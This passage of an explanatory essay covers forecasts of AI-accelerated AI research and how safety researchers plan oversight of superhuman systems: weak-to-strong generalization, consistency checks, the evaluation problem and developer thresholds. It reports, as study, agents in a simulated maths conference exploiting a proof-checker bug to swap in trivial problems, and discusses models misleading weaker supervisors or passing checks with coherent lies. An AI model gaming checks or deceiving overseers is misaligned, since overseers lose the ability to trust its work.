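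That plateau could be as high as the physical limits described earlier. It could also be much lower, because silicon chips or neural networks can do no better or because the training data lacks important information. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not help a system at tasks without a verifier, so feedback could make AI vastly better at mathematics while leaving it near human level at business strategy.

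### METR's estimate and the forecasts based on it

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside evidence so far about this feedback. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

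The estimate came mainly from Anthropic's version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

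Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An experiment on a single task gives a more direct but much narrower measurement. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compares two models on one task with a clear score, so it can't show how much faster a whole company works.

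Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that progress was about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it. They consider this much more significant than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of labour, for example, this speedup would require about 2.9 (1.7²) times as much labour.

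The forecasters at the AI Futures Project now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a chance of 35% to 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods gave these dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
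| Extending the speed-up that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the degree to which AI does Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would move several of the dates in the same direction.

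The speed-up could also be temporary. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, argued that companies have been rapidly scaling up expensive new training methods from a very small base, which they can't do indefinitely. He added that the ECI began rising faster at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help. METR agrees that other causes probably played a part in late 2025, but thinks AI is now the main cause.

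Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of when AI will do all AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. He sees strong new evidence that full automation is close, but weaker evidence that an explosion will follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. The doubled pace does count against economists who expected such a shortage to prevent any large speed-up. Davidson's caution about an explosion seems fair, since a single measurement of faster progress can't determine whether r is above 1.

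### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have made errors in both directions:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Ajeya Cotra: longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | about a work week by November |
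| AI Futures Project, August 2026: chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI by November | under 4% | METR's figures imply about 1.7 |

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) mostly predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. According to a note added to *AI 2027*, the scenario showed the year its writers considered most likely, and their median forecasts were somewhat later.

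Others also expected too much progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled finding "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by that August. METR later estimated that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about three and a half hours.

Progress the next year was faster than expected. Cotra, a researcher at METR, made her forecast when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, and put an 80% chance on the longest horizon being below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she writes that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

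The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028. By November he thought a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive in 2027. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but changes this large show that each date was much more uncertain than a single median conveys.

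### Forecasting without a reference class

All of these scored forecasts concern either money or abilities that people could still measure against their own, so they don't show how well anyone can forecast progress far above human level. Someone estimating the cost of a bridge can look up what hundreds of similar bridges cost. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. None exists for general-purpose systems that have passed human level, so sceptics argue that extending a trend beyond that point is little more than a guess.

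Games are the closest precedent, and programs surpassed humans in chess and Go. But a game's rules score every result exactly, and forecasters don't know whether progress will look the same in work that lacks exact scoring. The forecasting contests described earlier suggest a different pattern, since bots caught up with professionals but haven't yet moved clearly ahead.

An equation that reaches infinity can fit the past well and still fail as a forecast, as happened with human population. Ord mentions the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to about two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within a decade or so of their paper, and the world's population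 was a little over 8 billion when that date came.

That example doesn't show that AI progress will slow at human level. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, which has no obvious counterpart in AI research. The lack of a reference class is just as much a problem for anyone who predicts a plateau, since they need a specific reason to expect one at a particular level. Genewein and colleagues accept that by the end of the decade, current methods could reach their limits or effective compute could grow a thousandfold. They warn that when growth compounds, uncertainty increases so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

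## How safety researchers plan for a gap they cannot specify

In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind based their safety plan on the assumption that no limit will hold AI near human ability. If there were such a limit, people could go on checking AI's work. Without one, developers have to plan for systems whose work people can't check, and they don't know how capable those systems will be.

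### The assumption of no human ceiling

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume that advances in AI "will not cease once they achieve parity" with the most capable human at a given task. They support this with three claims:

1. AI has already surpassed people at several tasks, including chess, Go and predicting the shapes of proteins.
2. AI systems are becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks.
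3. There is no known principled argument that AI will stop improving once it matches the best humans.

They call their evidence for the last claim "somewhat anecdotal", because they had simply looked for such an argument and not found one.

In 2026 Genewein and colleagues at the company, three of whom had also worked on the safety plan, described the abstraction barrier, the idea that models trained on human concepts can't form new ones. This is a principled argument for a ceiling near human level, though nobody has shown that it is correct. Neil Lawrence's argument that uncertainty limits intelligence is a weaker objection to the claim, because it doesn't explain why the limit would be close to human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor do give a reason, but only for particular tasks such as forecasting elections, where they think trained people are already near the limit.

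The assumption is also too broad as worded, since no AI can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses. A more careful version is that, for most tasks, nobody has established a limit near human level. That is enough for safety planning, which only requires that much more capable systems be a serious possibility.

Because of this assumption, DeepMind's approach has to use AI to supervise AI. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the capability gap widens, so they don't want to rely on people alone. Their main proposal is "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge another system's work, such as by pointing out flaws. They expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in safety research. They describe the whole approach as exploratory, so these are research plans, not binding promises.

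Shah and colleagues designed their plan for systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. They think overseers could cope with a system moderately more capable than themselves, but they leave superintelligence to future research. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI won't make large jumps in ability without large increases in computing power or research effort. If so, developers could test their methods on each generation of AI before building the next, and well-trained systems could help train their successors safely. This works only if a less capable supervisor can train a more capable system at every step.

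### Weak models supervising strong ones

Nobody can yet test whether people could supervise a superintelligence, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a small version of the experiment at OpenAI with two models. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. They then calculated

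share of the gap recovered = (result − weak)/(strong − weak)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% after training on correct answers but 75% after training on the small model's labels. The share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or one half. The share would be 0 if the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 if it did as well as it does after training on correct answers.

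The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors. Burns and colleagues think this is because a large model learns most of what it needs in pretraining, so the supervisor's labels mainly show it which task to do. But the share of their full ability that the large models recovered varied greatly from task to task.

On 22 language tasks, the smallest supervisor recovered about 25% of the gap to the largest model. The researchers raised this to nearly 80% by also rewarding the large model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. In predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the share was usually only about 10%, or a score of 63% in the example above. This result is the most worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

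Burns and colleagues also tested the kind of step-by-step approach that DeepMind's plan relies on. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised an even larger one. This helped considerably in chess but only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in predicting people's preferences.

When the gap was large, the stronger model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have helped, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers.

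*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces these limits to the quality of the weak model and to training that fits its labels too closely. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the weak model's error is 0.30 and they disagree by 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. Researchers can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, so this result could be useful for superhuman systems if the assumptions are first shown to hold for them.

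A gap between two models may also be a poor stand-in for a gap between people and a superintelligence. Burns and colleagues point out that a superhuman model will probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it could easily learn to give the answers people expect, including the wrong ones. Their large models had not learned nearly as much about the small models' mistakes. The large models were also pretrained on text with many human-level answers, but no text contains superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. The experiments don't test a model that is trying to mislead its supervisor.

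The formula cannot be used above human level. To calculate the share recovered, researchers need the score of a model trained on correct answers, and nobody will have those answers for the hardest tasks. A developer could then see that a system had outperformed its supervisors on the questions they could check, but not how much of its ability they had failed to bring out, or how it behaved on the other questions.

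### Checks that need no correct answer

Researchers can sometimes show that a system is wrong without knowing the right answer. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed doing this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They looked for pairs of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other, and tested whether a model's answers were.

Researchers using consistency checks found contradictions even in a superhuman chess program, which gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sports records would get worse over time, which can't happen. A model acting as a judge refused a defendant bail, then granted it after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. Kenneth Regan's chess program couldn't reliably detect mistakes that it would also make, but a consistency check avoids that problem because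 it compares a system only with itself.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a later paper by Paleka and others, measures how serious a contradiction is by how much money a bettor could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. By its own estimates, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the first candidate wins, and the same for the second. It would then pay $1.20 for bets that return at most $1, and lose at least 20 cents whatever happened. Forecasters with fewer such contradictions also tended to make more accurate forecasts, so the checks can give an indication of accuracy before the real results are known.

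But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance never contradicts itself about whether something will or won't happen, but its forecasts are useless. A system that told a coherent set of lies could also pass the checks. If developers trained a model on them, it might learn to make its answers agree without making them more accurate. The checks are therefore much better at exposing a faulty system than at showing one is safe.

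### The evaluation problem

Developers need substitutes like these because tests based on human answers stop distinguishing between systems above human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem". Suppose experts write the answer key for a 100-question exam and get four answers wrong. A system that is always right scores 96, while one that shares the experts' mistakes scores 100. Loss on human text also rewards copying people's mistakes.

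This could slow AI progress as well as make it harder to measure. If developers can't tell which of two superhuman systems is better, they don't know which changes to their training helped. Genewein and colleagues warn that progress might then stall, or that systems might learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. They describe an experiment in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

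One proposed substitute is to rate AI systems by having them compete, as people already do with chess programs. This needs no human answers, but it shows only which system is stronger at a particular game. A program can also top the ratings despite a serious weakness that its usual opponents never exploit, as the Go program KataGo did.

AI could also write the tests. A program can multiply two large primes and give another program the product to factor, a problem the first program couldn't solve itself. This works when the problem can be built from its answer or when a verifier can check the result, but neither is possible for a business strategy. A third proposal is to generate patterns from computer programs of increasing length and test how well systems predict what comes next. Such puzzles are endless, but nobody knows how well skill at them would carry over to medicine or diplomacy.

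Developers could instead measure progress towards an open-ended goal, such as scientific discovery or higher economic productivity. This comes closest to measuring what people want from AI, but results come slowly and are hard to interpret. Productivity, for example, also depends on how many companies use a system and how well they use it. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no one yet knows how to measure general ability above human level with a practical set of tests. They add that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks.

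### Acting at a threshold

A developer who can't measure the whole gap can still choose in advance a level of ability that will trigger extra precautions. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026 the company announced in a securities filing that it considered this threshold met. It based this decision on the pace of its research and the models it expected to build, not on the abilities of its existing models.

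A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the assessment covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing concerns the likely course of Anthropic's research.

Setting a threshold is simpler than forecasting the whole gap, but someone still has to judge when a system has reached it. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, both its researchers and the company's remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A company that waits for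 clear observations may therefore find out months too late. Acting on expectations avoids this delay, but it depends on forecasts, which have often been wrong, and on the company's willingness to act on them.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks that month, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, but the safeguards had to improve before the next stage of training could begin.

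The delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of the postponement as 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence.

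| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

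The waiting periods have larger effects because they apply to every new model. They don't stop research, since developers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. All the estimates come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so they don't confirm one another. The estimates also measure only lost time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to fix serious weaknesses in its security, the benefit could far outweigh two or three days of slower progress.

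### How much caution an unknown gap justifies

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these measures are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He had earlier compared Amodei's call for a slowdown to slowing to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, he thought 85 was a more accurate figure than 50.

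Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate a slowdown with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely.

One objection to planning for an unlimited gap is that it can justify any precaution. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. It is worth the money if the catastrophe would cost more than $1,000 trillion. If planners can assume a superintelligence of any power, they can assume a loss that large, so even a nearly useless measure would seem worth funding. The same reasoning could support building AI faster if there were a one-in-a-million chance that doing so would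 prevent the catastrophe.

The objection is a good one against arguments that rely only on how large the gap might be. Häggström's argument also depends on the canyon's edge being close, which evidence could support or weaken. A driver in fog can keep to a speed that lets the car stop within the visible distance, and can work out that speed without knowing how deep the canyon is. DeepMind's plan similarly tries to prepare for the next few increases in scale, not for every possible superintelligence.

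The same rule, though, requires a driver who can see nothing to stop. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much researchers can learn about the next systems by testing today's. Shah and colleagues assume that ability won't jump far ahead of computing power and research effort, but they set no limit on how quickly those inputs could grow. If AI speeds up its own development, researchers may have only weeks to test each generation before the next one arrives.
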